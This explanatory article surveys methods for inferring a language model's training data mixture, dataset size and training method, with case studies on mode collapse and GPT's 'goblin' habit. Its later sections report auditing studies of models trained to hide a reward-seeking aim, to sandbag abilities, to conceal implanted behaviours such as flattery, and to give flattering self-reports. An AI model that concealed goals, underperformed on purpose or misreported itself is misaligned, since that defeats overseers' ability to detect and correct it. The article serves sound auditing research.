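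Luo and colleagues tested this on open models with published pre-training mixtures. They measured success by overlap:

overlap = 1 − ½ Σ |true share − estimated share|

A perfect estimate scores 100%. With six broad domains, the method scored 95% on Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA and 94% on the first OLMo. With 17 domains, it scored between 62% and 66% on three models. On StarCoder, a programming model trained on 87 languages, it scored 30%. The method estimated that Python made up 27% of StarCoder's data, but the true figure was 9%. It missed Java completely, though Java made up 13% of the data.

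The high scores are less impressive than they look, because all the models with six domains learned mostly from web pages. A calculation from the paper's figures shows that guessing LLaMA's published mixture for every model would have done about as well.

| Model | LLMSurgeon | Assuming LLaMA's mixture |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | 94.5% | 90.7% |
| OLMo 2 | 89.2% | 86.1% |
| OLMo 3 | 86.4% | 89.2% |
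| Amber | 78.9% | 81.2% |

For a fairer test, the researchers trained three small GPT-2 models, each on a different mixture of the same seven domains. For comparison, the last column shows the score for guessing that all seven had equal shares.

| Training mixture | LLMSurgeon | Guessing equal shares |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 75.6% | 82.9% |
| 70% books | 50.2% | 44.3% |
| 75% web pages | 87.5% | 53.6% |

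The method clearly detected the web-heavy mixture, but it was little better than the guess on the book-heavy one and worse on the balanced one. It was better at estimating the share of a single unusual type of text. When the researchers replaced 5%, 10% or 20% of the training text with toxic text, it estimated 7.9%, 12.0% and 22.7%, respectively.

Most of the accuracy comes from the counting. On the five models where Luo and colleagues tested the method with and without the correction, the correction added between 0.9 and 3.9 points to the raw count's score. The choice of prompt can matter far more. Prompts in an explanatory style cut the score for OLMo 1B from 94% to 23%, but raised the score for Amber from 79% to 92%. An investigator who didn't know the true mixture couldn't tell whether the prompts had raised or lowered the score.

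### What would have to hold for fine-tuning data

To apply this method to a fine-tuning set, an investigator would need samples that reflect that set rather than the far larger body of pre-training text. Luo and colleagues warn that instruction tuning and RLHF may shift a model's output away from its pre-training mixture, but the shifted output may not match the fine-tuning mixture either. With open weights, an investigator can give the model an empty user turn, which makes it write requests like those it was tuned on. These samples may still misrepresent the proportions of the fine-tuning set. Barbero and colleagues suspected that OLMo 2 rarely produced one kind of example from its training set, and later preference training or reinforcement learning could change the proportions again.

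The list of domains also has to be complete. Suppose the true mixture in the earlier example is 30% code, 50% chat and 20% mathematics, but the classifier has no category for mathematics and labels 40% of the mathematics samples as code. It then labels 40% of all the samples as code, and the correction gives an estimate of 37.5% code instead of the true 30%.

The domains must differ in their text as well as their origin. When Luo and colleagues tried to separate Common Crawl, an archive of web pages, from C4, a filtered version of it, the score for LLaMA 7B fell from 95% to 42%. Instruction datasets often overlap too, since many contain Alpaca's prompts or rewrites of them.

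An estimate of a dataset's mixture needs to specify whether it measures the share of examples or of tokens. If half the examples are chats of 500 tokens and half are reasoning of 10,000 tokens, reasoning makes up 50% of the examples but 95% of the tokens.

In *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested the counting approach on fine-tuning data, but asked a narrower question. They tuned three models of about 7 or 8 billion parameters on 6,500 exchanges between patients and doctors, in which 30%, 50% or 70% of the patients were female. They then gave each model three openings, such as "Hi, doctor, I have a medical question", collected 2,000 continuations of each, and had GPT-4o label the patient's gender.

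The results depended on whether the training program had masked the patient's words. The table gives the range of average errors across the three proportions, in percentage points.

| Model | Trained on the whole conversation | Trained on the answers only |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 | 1.7 to 3.3 | 1.5 to 36.5 |
| Pythia | 2.2 to 5.6 | 10.3 to 46.8 |
| Llama 3 | 0.6 to 1.3 | 5.8 to 23.6 |

Patients usually reveal their gender in their own words, which a model is less likely to learn if it is trained only on the answers (masking). When 30% of the patients were female, the estimate from the masked Llama 1 model was about 67%. Masking mattered less for medical conditions, which appear in both halves of the conversation. In a separate set of 50,000 conversations, 12.7% concerned digestive disorders, and the estimates from Llama 3 were off by about 1.8 points with or without masking. The errors were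 larger for childbirth, which made up 10.6% of the set: 4.6 points without masking and 7.7 with it.

To improve the results for masked models, the researchers tuned at least 35 more models on known proportions of female patients and learned which words became more common as the proportion rose. This cut the error for Llama 3 to between 7 and 11 points. But an outsider using this method needs similar data, the same base model and training method, and the size of the hidden dataset, which is one of the main things they would want to find out.

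The simpler counting method worked well here, but the conditions were favourable. The investigators knew the subject of the data, all of the data was about that subject, and the model was not trained further afterwards. None of these conditions holds for a general assistant, and many developers also mask the prompts during fine-tuning.

### Evidence in the tokenizer

The tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens, is trained separately, on its own data. Most developers use byte-pair encoding, which starts with single bytes, finds the pair of neighbouring tokens that occurs most often in the training text, merges that pair into a new token, and repeats until the vocabulary is large enough. The finished tokenizer lists the merges in the order they were made. Even companies with closed models often publish the tokenizer so that customers can work out what a request will cost.

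Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Mixture Inference*, use the order of the merges to work out the mixture of text the tokenizer was trained on. Each merge must have been the most common pair at the time. If α_i is the share of category *i*, and c_i(pair) is how often a pair occurs in a sample of that category, then at every step

Σ α_i c_i(merged pair) ≥ Σ α_i c_i(any other pair)

Take a tokenizer trained on English and Python, with these invented counts per thousand pairs:

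| Pair | English | Python |
|---|---|---|
| two spaces | 2 | 40 |
| t, h | 30 | 8 |
| s, e | 10 | 20 |

Suppose the tokenizer merged the two spaces first. If the share of Python is *α*, then 2(1 − α) + 40α must be at least 30(1 − α) + 8α, so *α* is at least 47%. If it merged "t" and "h" next, ahead of "s" and "e", then by the same reasoning *α* is at most 62.5%. Thousands of merges narrow the range much further. The investigator has only samples of each category, so the real method allows small violations of these inequalities and looks for the mixture that minimizes their total.

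In tests on tokenizers with known training data, the typical error was about 0.02 percentage points for mixtures of five languages and just over one point for five kinds of English text. When the researchers deliberately used mismatched samples, counting pairs in Wikipedia articles for tokenizers trained on general web text, the error for ten languages rose to nearly two points.

However, the method measures the tokenizer's training data, which may differ from the model's. Hayase and colleagues estimated that the training data for LLaMA's tokenizer was 23% books and 11% web pages, while Meta reported that the model's pre-training data was 4.5% books and 82% web pages. The researchers think Meta trained the tokenizer on a different mixture. Developers also reuse tokenizers from other models. The first 100,000 merges in Llama 3's tokenizer come from GPT-3.5's, and the early OLMo models used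 one made for GPT-NeoX, an older open model.

A tokenizer also normally exists before pre-training begins, so its merges can't reflect instruction data that the developer collected later. An estimated 63% of the text used to train GPT-3.5's tokenizer was code, which suggests what OpenAI intended the model for but isn't evidence of the share of code in its fine-tuning data.

The same limit applies to tests for particular datasets. *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test that compares the real tokenizer with others trained with and without a suspected dataset. *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales* (2026) finds that rare vocabulary entries reveal the dataset. A positive result would show only that a developer had the dataset when building the tokenizer.

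### The strange tokens in gpt-oss

OpenAI's models since GPT-4o share a vocabulary of about 200,000 tokens. In *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined the tokens with more than two Chinese characters and classed 773 of them (46.6%) as polluted, mostly by gambling and pornography. Frequent pairs merge early, so a token's position in the vocabulary roughly indicates how common it was in the tokenizer's training data. From this, the researchers estimated that pages related to one Japanese adult actress made up about 0.5% of GPT-4o's Chinese pre-training data. They checked the method on public datasets but could not check the GPT-4o figure, which again assumes that the tokenizer and the model learned from similar text.

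GPT-4o could repeat only 54% of the polluted tokens, compared with 96% of normal Chinese ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the polluted tokens were common in pre-training but absent from later stages. If so, a model's failure to handle a token is weak evidence that its fine-tuning data left that token out.

OpenAI's release of the gpt-oss weights in August 2025 let outsiders examine the model's *embedding* for each token, the list of numbers that represents the token inside the model. An analysis posted online that September compared the magnitudes of these embeddings. About 936 were very small, nearly all for reserved tokens and unused bytes, which suggested that these tokens had never occurred in training. Among English tokens, "code", "accordingly" and "Moreover" had some of the largest embeddings. The author thought this might mean that training ended with reinforcement learning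 on code, or that training changes the embeddings of words used in reasoning especially strongly.

Some of the Chinese gambling and pornography tokens also had long embeddings. GPT-5, two smaller versions of it and both gpt-oss models were each asked four times to translate 50 Chinese tokens with long embeddings. They translated some reliably and others never. Since a model receives such a phrase as a single token and can't read the characters inside it, a correct translation suggests that the token occurred in the model's training data. Claude, which has a different tokenizer, translated all 50. Phrases that the OpenAI models recognised tended to appear more often on GitHub, with a rank correlation of 0.45.

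This is fairly good evidence that the models' training data contained some phrases from adult websites. It doesn't show how much of this text there was or at what stage of training it was used. The phrases may not have come directly from the websites, because GitHub hosts lists of banned words for content moderation. The link with GitHub is also weak, since a phrase that is common there is probably common elsewhere.

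One reader also objected that many things affect the length of an embedding, so only experiments that changed the training could establish the cause. The reader added that the argument about unused tokens depends on details of the training program and on whether the model uses the same table of embeddings for input and output. Another reader asked why the finding mattered, and the author replied that such phrases suggest OpenAI could filter its pre-training data better.

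### Mixture from the weights

If the weights of both the base model and the tuned model are public, an investigator can subtract one set from the other to see how fine-tuning changed them. Each kind of training text would have shifted the weights in a somewhat different direction.

*WARP* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) compares these pulls with the actual movement. The investigator needs labelled samples of every domain that might be in the dataset.

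1. Blend the weights of the base and tuned models in 15 different proportions, as a stand-in for the unknown path that training took.
2. At each point, calculate how a training step on each sample would change the weights, and how far that change points towards the tuned model.
3. Average the results for each domain and convert them into shares.

Suppose a model has only two parameters, and fine-tuning moved them in the direction (0.6, 0.8). If a step on code would change them by (1, 2), its score is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 2, or 2.2. If a step on chat would change them by (2, 0), its score is 1.2. The simplest version of the method raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total, which gives code 73% and chat 27%. (The real method also rescales the scores first.) These shares aren't guaranteed to match the true ones, so a second version converts scores to shares with a small network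 trained on models with known mixtures.

The researchers tested both versions on the smallest GPT-2 and on BERT, an older model mainly used to classify text. Both models have little more than 100 million parameters. Each fine-tuning set had 5,000 examples, and the "domains" were the classes within a single dataset, such as news topics or the star ratings of reviews. The table gives the average error per class in percentage points.

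| Method | BERT | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing equal shares | 15.4 | 15.4 |
| Counting examples that a membership test flags | 6.3 | 14.1 |
| WARP, simple version | 8.6 | 12.7 |
| WARP, trained version | 4.6 | 10.4 |

The trained version did best on both models. The paper also says that the simple version beat every alternative, but its table shows that the membership test did better on BERT. On GPT-2, the model more like today's assistants, even the trained version reduced the error by only a third compared with guessing equal shares. Huang, Goyal and colleagues leave open whether the method would work on a large model after several kinds of post-training.

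Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, use the same difference in weights to look for suitable texts. Their program searches a large public collection and adds one text at a time, choosing texts that together would move the base model towards the tuned one. It evaluates them together because the individually best texts tend to be nearly identical. For classification tasks, the tuned model supplies the labels.

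In one test, researchers tuned a GPT-2 model with 355 million parameters to sort news stories, then selected 1,000 Wikipedia passages from a pool of 10,000. A new model trained on the selected passages sorted 80% of news stories correctly, compared with 66% for passages chosen at random and 88% for the original data. The gap between the selected passages and the original data was wider in a test with 14 categories, where accuracy was 60% with the selected passages and 88% with the original data.

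The team also fine-tuned Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on ordinary text. Selected texts again trained a better model than random ones, but by the paper's measures they were hardly any more similar to the original data. The paper contradicts itself about which of two datasets was the original and which was the pool. The method therefore finds useful substitutes, whose mixture needn't match that of the hidden dataset. For example, Wikipedia passages can teach a model to classify news even if the developer used no Wikipedia text. When Morris and colleagues added the true training examples to the pool, the selected texts became more similar to the original data as the share of true examples in the pool grew.

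### Size from the weights

The best results on dataset size come from image generators tuned with LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. Ordinary fine-tuning can change every number in a model's weight matrices, which are large tables of parameters. LoRA leaves each original matrix *W* as it was and adds the product of two much thinner ones:

W′ = W + BA

If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With a *rank* of 16, *B* has 16 columns and *A* has 16 rows, so together they hold about 131,000 numbers, or 0.8% as many. Training only *A* and *B* takes fewer computing resources, and people can share these small matrices as a separate file.

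In *Dataset Size Recovery from LoRA Weights*, Salama, Kahana and colleagues (2024) found that smaller datasets left larger changes in these matrices. They attribute this to overfitting, because a model trained repeatedly on the same few images adapts to them more strongly. Their method describes each matrix product by its *singular values*, which measure how strongly it acts in each of its main directions. For each layer, it finds the most similar matrix from models tuned on datasets of known size and uses that size as an estimate. The final answer is the most common estimate across the layers.

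| Possible sizes (images) | Correct |
|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 or 6 | 69% |
| 1, 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 | 86% |
| 1, 50, 100, 500 or 1,000 | 92% |

All of these models were versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator. The method only had to choose from a short list, so the 92% doesn't mean it could tell 700 images from 800. The method is also easy to disrupt, since adding mirror images during training reduced accuracy in the middle range from 86% to 60%.

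Salama and colleagues didn't test language models, in which extra passes over a larger dataset might change the model as strongly as training on a smaller one. An investigator would also need example models trained with a similar recipe, but the recipe for a commercial assistant is usually secret too.

*Embedding-Space Fingerprinting of LoRA Fine-Tunes* (2026) reports that a classifier using only generated text identified the domain of the training data for 23 of 36 language models tuned with LoRA (64%). Adding token probabilities didn't improve this. Because the sample is so small, the true rate could be anywhere from 42% to 86% on the paper's more cautious calculation. The classifier picks one domain for the whole dataset, so it doesn't estimate a mixture.

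### Size from outputs alone

No published study appears to estimate the number of examples in a language model's fine-tuning set from the model's outputs alone. One possible approach is *capture-recapture*, which ecologists use to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark and release them, and then count how many marked fish turn up in a second catch.

Suppose an investigator uses the empty-turn method to recover 2,000 distinct training examples, then recovers a second batch of 2,000, and finds that 50 appear in both. The first batch therefore makes up 2.5% of the second. If it also makes up 2.5% of the whole dataset, the dataset has

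N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m = 2,000 × 2,000 / 50 = 80,000

examples, where *n₁* and *n₂* are the sizes of the batches and *m* is the number they share. Chance alone could easily have made the overlap 36 or 64, so the range is roughly 62,500 to 111,000.

That range assumes that every example is equally easy to recover, which is false for language models. Say the dataset really has 100,000 examples, of which the model has memorised 10,000 well. Each batch contains 1,800 of these and only 200 of the other 90,000. The expected overlap is

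1,800² / 10,000 + 200² / 90,000 ≈ 324

and the estimate comes out at about 12,300, less than an eighth of the true size. Unequal memorisation always lowers the estimate in this way, because the same well-remembered examples keep turning up. Examples that the model never reproduces don't count at all.

Invented examples make the estimate too high instead. Suppose the model made up half of the prompts in each batch, all of them plausible and none repeated. The two sets of 1,000 real examples still have 50 in common, so the correct estimate is 1,000 × 1,000 / 50, or 20,000. An investigator who couldn't tell real examples from invented ones would count all 2,000 in each batch and again get 80,000, four times too many. This mistake is likely because most of what OLMo 2 wrote in response to an empty turn seems to have resembled its training data without copying it.

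The estimate also depends on the rule for matching examples. If the investigator treats two pizza problems with different numbers as the same example, the overlap grows and the estimate shrinks. The estimate grows if a changed comma is enough to make two examples different. The errors may partly cancel out, but without the dataset nobody can say by how much. The safest conclusion from the two batches is that, if all the recovered examples are genuine, the dataset has at least 3,950 examples, the number of different ones the investigator has found.

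Even this requires recovering examples in bulk, which so far has required access to open weights. Researchers could measure the errors by running the procedure on OLMo 2 without consulting its training data, then comparing the result with the true figure of 939,000.

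## How can a guess about the training method be tested?

Outsiders often guess at a model's training method from the way it writes, and developers occasionally publish the answer later. OpenAI has done so in two well-known cases. In 2022, many researchers wrongly blamed RLHF for one model's repetitive answers. In 2026, users offered various theories about why newer models kept mentioning goblins, and one was nearly right.

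### A model with one answer

In 2022 OpenAI sold access to davinci, the base model of GPT-3, and to text-davinci-002, an assistant that followed instructions. A researcher at Conjecture, an AI safety company, noticed that the assistant gave almost the same reply every time to an odd question such as "Are bugs real?" It wrote that there was no one answer and people had to decide for themselves. The researcher sampled at a *temperature* of 1, which draws each token according to the model's own probabilities. The base model's replies varied widely at this setting, but the assistant often gave its next token a probability above 99%.

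The researcher called this *mode collapse* and found it elsewhere. When asked for a random whole number between 0 and 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with 42 slightly more likely, while the assistant was much more likely to pick 97 than any other number. With other wordings, the assistant's most likely number was usually 97, 33 or 42, with a probability of roughly 10% to 70%. In completions of a story about a lawyer hired by a Google chatbot, the lawyer kept walking out. When the researcher changed a sentence halfway through the answer about bugs, the model usually still produced the same ending, once word for word. Raising the temperature to 1.4 changed little, and at 1.9 the text soon turned to nonsense.

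The essay's original title named RLHF as the cause, and there were good reasons to think so. Reinforcement learning favours whichever answer scores best, so a model might well learn to put all its probability on one answer, whereas pre-training penalises a model for being confident when several continuations are plausible. OpenAI had also published *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, which described how it trained InstructGPT with human demonstrations, a reward model and then reinforcement learning. The company described the assistants it sold as InstructGPT models, and most readers assumed that the paper applied to them. Nobody objected when the researcher talked to dozens of people over several months about behaviour "due to RLHF".

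A side note in OpenAI's announcement mentioned that the models on sale used a "similar but slightly different" method. The company explained the difference later in 2022, in an index of its models. According to the entry reproduced in *Benchmarking Generation and Evaluation Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2023), OpenAI had fine-tuned text-davinci-002 on human-written demonstrations and on model outputs that raters had given 7 out of 7. OpenAI called this form of supervised fine-tuning FeedME. It used reinforcement learning to train the next version, text-davinci-003, which *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* (2023) describes as an improved text-davinci-002.

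People still disagree about who was to blame for the mistake. A forum post titled *openai lied about sft vs rlhf* accuses the company of deceiving its readers. One reply points out that OpenAI never explicitly equated the two models, though a reader could easily think it had. Another asks for a single example of someone who understood the documents correctly between January and October 2022. Whoever is right, the wide agreement among researchers was very weak evidence, because they had all drawn the same conclusion from the same few documents.

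Even if text-davinci-002 was not itself trained with RLHF, RLHF may have influenced it indirectly. An OpenAI researcher later said that the top-rated samples it was trained on came from a mix of earlier models, with few if any from base models, but did not specify how OpenAI had trained those models. If some had been trained with RLHF, text-davinci-002 could have picked up its narrow habits by imitating them.

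### Did reinforcement learning make it worse?

Once text-davinci-003 was available, other researchers at Conjecture compared it with text-davinci-002 and the base model of both, code-davinci-002. They measured how evenly each model spread its probability over the possible next tokens, using *entropy*:

H = − Σ p log₂ p

A model that gives each of 100 numbers a probability of 1% has an entropy of 6.6 bits. If it gives one number 70% and divides the rest equally among the other 99, the entropy is 2.9 bits.

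The model trained with RLHF did not share the strong preference for 97. Across four prompts that asked for random numbers, no model consistently had the lowest entropy. The researchers also gave the opening of the lawyer story to davinci, which had no instruction tuning, and someone left in six of its ten continuations. They used a temperature of 0.3, which makes any model more repetitive and doesn't match the original conditions. But the result suggests that fine-tuning contributed less to one of the most striking examples of mode collapse than it seemed to.

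Critics replied that next-token entropy is the wrong measure. OpenAI had once overtrained a model to write positive text, and the characters in its stories always ended up at a wedding party, though the individual words might be as hard to predict as in any other story. One critic found text-davinci-003 much harder to steer than text-davinci-002 in longer work, especially away from cheerful poems. The comparison therefore showed that supervised training can produce narrow output and that RLHF need not narrow every answer, but it did not establish which narrows a model's writing more.

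This is why the original observation could not settle the question. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a model trained with RLHF has a 0.9 probability of producing narrow outputs like these, and a model trained only on demonstrations and top-rated samples has a probability of 0.7. Starting from even odds, the probability of RLHF becomes

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.7) = 56%

Twelve independent observations of the same strength would raise the probability above 95%. But the number 97, the answer about bugs and the other repetitive replies came from one model and may share a cause, so they might count for little more than a single observation. A better test would be to look for something likely under one method and unlikely under the other. If the probabilities were 0.6 and 0.1, one observation would raise a probability of 50% to 86%.

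### The goblins

In March 2026, pants2 asked on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, why GPT-5.4 kept using the word "goblins" (*Why is GPT-5.4 obsessed with Goblins?*). One reader suspected a hidden watermark. Others thought the model had learned engineers' slang for bugs, perhaps encouraged by reinforcement learning. Ace Linguist (2026) traced goblins in personal chats back to late March 2025, soon after the release of GPT-4.5, and wondered whether OpenAI had added a lot of text from Reddit and Tumblr, but acknowledged that this was a guess.

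More theories appeared in April, when users found that OpenAI had instructed GPT-5.5, in its programming tool Codex, not to mention goblins. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* reports that the instruction also covered gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, unless they were clearly relevant. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* collected some of the explanations. The blogger Scott Alexander guessed that a few RLHF raters had liked this sort of imagery and that training had exaggerated their taste. Another commentator attributed the goblins to reinforcement learning on code, since programmers like to call a strange bug "cursed".

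That post then tested five GPT models, mostly with ten samples per prompt. Asked for a creature beginning with G, GPT-5.5 answered "giraffe" all ten times. Asked what it would like to discuss about fantasy and adventure, it never mentioned goblins. The post treated these results as evidence against RLHF and leaned towards the explanation that programming personas elicited the goblin mentions.

OpenAI published its own explanation almost immediately, in *Where the goblins came from* (2026). The company had first noticed the habit in November 2025, when use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1 and "gremlin" rose 52%. With GPT-5.4 the increase was larger, and most of it came from users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality. That setting accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. Per response, the rate was therefore

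(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

times as high as in the rest of ChatGPT.

The Nerdy personality's system prompt asked for playful language, which explained part of the rise in creature mentions. To explain the rest, OpenAI compared outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with other outputs for the same task. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score the outputs with these words higher. OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but as training went on, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without the prompt.

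OpenAI then describes a loop in which reinforcement learning made creature words more common in the model's outputs, and the company reused some outputs as examples for supervised fine-tuning, where the next model could learn the habit by imitation. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples with goblins and gremlins. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy setting, yet it used the words more than GPT-5.4 did.

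The recycled data is a good explanation for this increase, but OpenAI doesn't report training a version of GPT-5.5 without those examples, so we can't tell from its account how much they contributed. Alexander's guess was close because a reward was responsible. His suggestion that raters loved goblins remains unconfirmed, since OpenAI doesn't say whether people or another model produced the scores.

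| Finding | Could users have discovered it? |
|---|---|
| Newer models used creature words more | Yes, by counting words in saved replies |
| The Nerdy setting made them more common | Yes, by asking the same questions with the setting on and off |
| Codex carried an instruction against them | Yes, because Codex stores its instructions on the user's computer |
| Nerdy produced two-thirds of all goblins | No, this needs ChatGPT's traffic records |
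| The Nerdy reward favoured them | No, this needs the reward scores |
| The habit spread during training | No, this needs outputs saved as training went on |
| The fine-tuning data contained them | No, this needs the dataset |

Arena, a website where visitors compare chatbots, published a plot of how often GPT models used "goblin" and related terms over time, based on ordinary traffic without OpenAI's anti-goblin instruction. This was much better evidence than the test with ten samples per prompt. A model that makes a bad metaphor about goblins while explaining a software bug won't necessarily favor "goblin" over "giraffe" in a word game. Ten samples are also too few. If a model mentions goblins in one reply in 200, the chance of seeing none in ten replies is 0.995¹⁰, or 95%.

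Researchers are also developing ways to measure this kind of influence during training. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a mathematical framework for identifying which training pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning, though someone who sees only the finished model can't observe those pressures.

### Blind tests of investigators

Researchers can train a model in secret and see what investigators find, so they don't have to wait for a company to reveal what it did. In 2025 a group led by Anthropic trained a model to do whatever it believed reward models would score highly, and to conceal this aim. Four teams then tried to discover what was wrong with it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three succeeded. Those three had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only send it prompts.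 Because there were only four teams, and weights and data were always provided together, we can't tell from this exercise which kind of access mattered more.

In another game that year, one team trained models to hide some of their abilities, and another team tried to identify them but failed. *Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that none of ten detection methods worked reliably, including some that examined the model's internals or trained it further.

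A game with human teams is hard to repeat because the players know the answer afterwards. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore built 56 models and had an AI investigator, a version of Claude, examine them. Each model had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers taught the behaviours either with conversations that demonstrated them or with invented documents that described them. They then trained the models not to confess, using one of two methods. The investigator questioned a model at length and submitted ten guesses. It made 16 attempts on each model with each set of tools.

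| Tool added to ordinary chat | Attempts with a correct guess |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Transcripts from an automated safety test | 30.9% |
| Altering the model's internals to make it more honest | 22.3% |
| Starting the model's replies for it | 51.6% |
| Having the model write the user's turn | 53.2% |
| Having the model continue plain text, with no template | 58.0% |

In the last three rows, a second AI model generated many prompts for the tool at once. Without the second model, the same tools did no better than ordinary chat, partly because the investigator seldom used them well. The researchers call all three tools "black-box" because they don't examine the model's internals. However, someone using a closed service usually can't remove the template or open a user's turn.

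The fifth row is the empty-turn method that others have used to extract fine-tuning data. One hidden behaviour was to give only positive feedback to people who worked at Anthropic. Ordinary questioning rarely exposed it, since few investigators would think to say they worked there. When the model wrote the user's side of the conversation, it invented users from Anthropic. The investigator followed this up and identified the behaviour in 14 of 16 attempts on a model trained with demonstrations, even though the researchers had masked the users' words in training.

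The investigator's success depended heavily on the training method. Averaged over all the tools, it succeeded in 51.3% of attempts on the easiest group of models, which had learned from documents, and 22.2% on the hardest, which had learned from demonstrations and been trained more strongly not to confess. An outsider studying a commercial model doesn't know which group it resembles.

These scores are also generous, because an attempt counted as a success if any one of the ten guesses was right. In most cases, at least nine of the ten were wrong. Sometimes the investigator had the evidence but misread it. One model grew more enthusiastic as a conversation went on, and although the transcripts described this directly, the investigator reported flattery. In addition, the contest required the investigator to identify only what a model did, not whether demonstrations or documents had taught it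 to do so.

### Asking the model

A model can give a fluent account of itself that has little to do with its behaviour. Similarly, many models give the wrong name for their maker. Simply asking the model about the goblins, as one reader of the Hacker News thread suggested, may therefore not produce a reliable answer.

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked 12 models to predict how they would act in nine sets of tests. In one set, they measured how often each model abandoned a correct answer in each subject when the user pushed back, and checked whether the model could predict which subjects it would do this in most often. They scored the predictions by correlation, where 1 is perfect and 0 is useless.

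| Basis for the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model's account of itself, from a description of the test | 0.04 |
| The same, after seeing the exact questions | 0.24 |
| Its account of "capable AI agents in general", after seeing the questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' accounts of themselves, after seeing the questions | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

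A model's description of itself was therefore no better a guide to its behaviour than its description of AI agents in general. It was also more flattering and understated harmful behaviour. The study looked at behaviour, not training history, but the same problem probably applies to both. A model's statement that it was trained with RLHF repeats something that is true of many assistants and common in articles about them.

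Models seem to have some knowledge of themselves. *Looking Inward* (2024) found that models trained to predict their own behaviour predicted it better than other models trained on the same data. However, an ordinary assistant hasn't had this training.

In Agarwal's (2026) *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, the hidden rule was to avoid five ingredients: garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce and sugar. Agarwal trained one set of Llama 3.1 8B models on recipes without these ingredients and another set by reinforcement learning, with a reward for leaving them out. The first three rows of the table give percentages of 100 new dishes.

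| Test | Before training | Supervised | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own ingredients include none of the five | 4% | 90% | 92% |
| Its list of a chef's ingredients includes at least one | 93% | 36% | 14% |
| Asked what it would avoid, it names at least one (told it has been trained to avoid some) | 65% | 19% | 19% |
| Banned ingredients it names as avoided, without that hint | 0.48 of 5 | 0.16 of 5 | 0.07 of 5 |

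The models followed the rule but became worse at stating it. This may be partly because the test asked them to write the words they had learned to avoid. When Agarwal asked what they would put in a dish, their answers predicted which ingredients would appear in the recipe with 88% accuracy, compared with 77% for a guess based on how often each ingredient usually appears. An investigator may therefore learn more from asking a model to do a task than from asking about its rules.

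The second row of the table separates the two training methods, at least in this experiment. The reward penalized the word "garlic" wherever it appeared, and models trained with that reward became much less likely to say that a chef would use it. The first row doesn't separate the methods, because both kinds of model avoided the ingredients about equally often. The garlic result comes from one small model and one reward, and it changed completely when Agarwal tried a different reward, so 14% is not a general signature of reinforcement learning.

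Shenoy and colleagues tried to make models' self-reports more reliable through training. Using nearly 600 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with a known behaviour, they trained a small add-on that made any of them describe what it had learned. They then attached it to models that weren't used in that training. With this tool, the AuditBench investigator succeeded 59% of the time. The paper gives 53% for the next best method, but AuditBench itself lists 58% for continuing plain text, which is only slightly lower. On a copy of the model from the 2025 game, the add-on brought out 16 of 52 behaviours, compared with two without it. The model had been trained directly on 15 of the 16 and had generalised to the other. The add-on never brought out the underlying aim of scoring well with reward models.

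The add-on also reported behaviours that weren't there, often ones from its own training set. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (Kutsyk and Zieliński, 2026) describes a newer version that detected all seven implanted behaviours and gave about half as many false reports. However, it needs the dataset used to fine-tune the model, so it is useful to developers but not to someone trying to find out what the dataset was.

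### A procedure

These cases suggest a way to test a guess about training before publishing it.

1. Write down the rival explanations, including the dull ones. A hidden system prompt, a habit of the base model and plain chance belong on the list next to RLHF.
2. Find an observation on which the rivals differ, and estimate how likely it is under each of them before looking. If the estimates are as close as 0.9 and 0.7, look for something else.
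3. Compare the model with its base and its siblings, ideally with copies saved between the stages of training.
4. Repeat the test with many samples and several kinds of prompt, including the kind of task in which people first noticed the behaviour.
5. Train a small open model on the supposed data, or by the supposed method, and train another without it.
6. Look for documents that could prove the guess wrong. The side note about a "slightly different" method was public all through the months when people were blaming RLHF.

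OLMo is useful for the third step because the Allen Institute releases copies of the model from different stages of training. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) used OLMo 3 to check a finding by Apollo Research and OpenAI that reinforcement learning can make a model more inclined to please whatever grades it. The effect did not appear. This counts against treating the effect as a general result of reinforcement learning, though it doesn't refute the original finding, which came from a different model.

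### Did human feedback teach ChatGPT to "delve"?

ChatGPT became known for overusing certain words, especially "delve". A popular explanation is that human raters liked such words and RLHF made them more common. There are at least two other serious explanations. The habit might have come from the base model's pre-training text, or from the responses used for instruction tuning, whether people or another model wrote them.

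The three explanations make different predictions about when the word becomes common:

| Source of the habit | Base model | After instruction tuning | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training text | High | High | High |
| Instruction data | Low | High | High |
| Human preferences | Low | Low | High |

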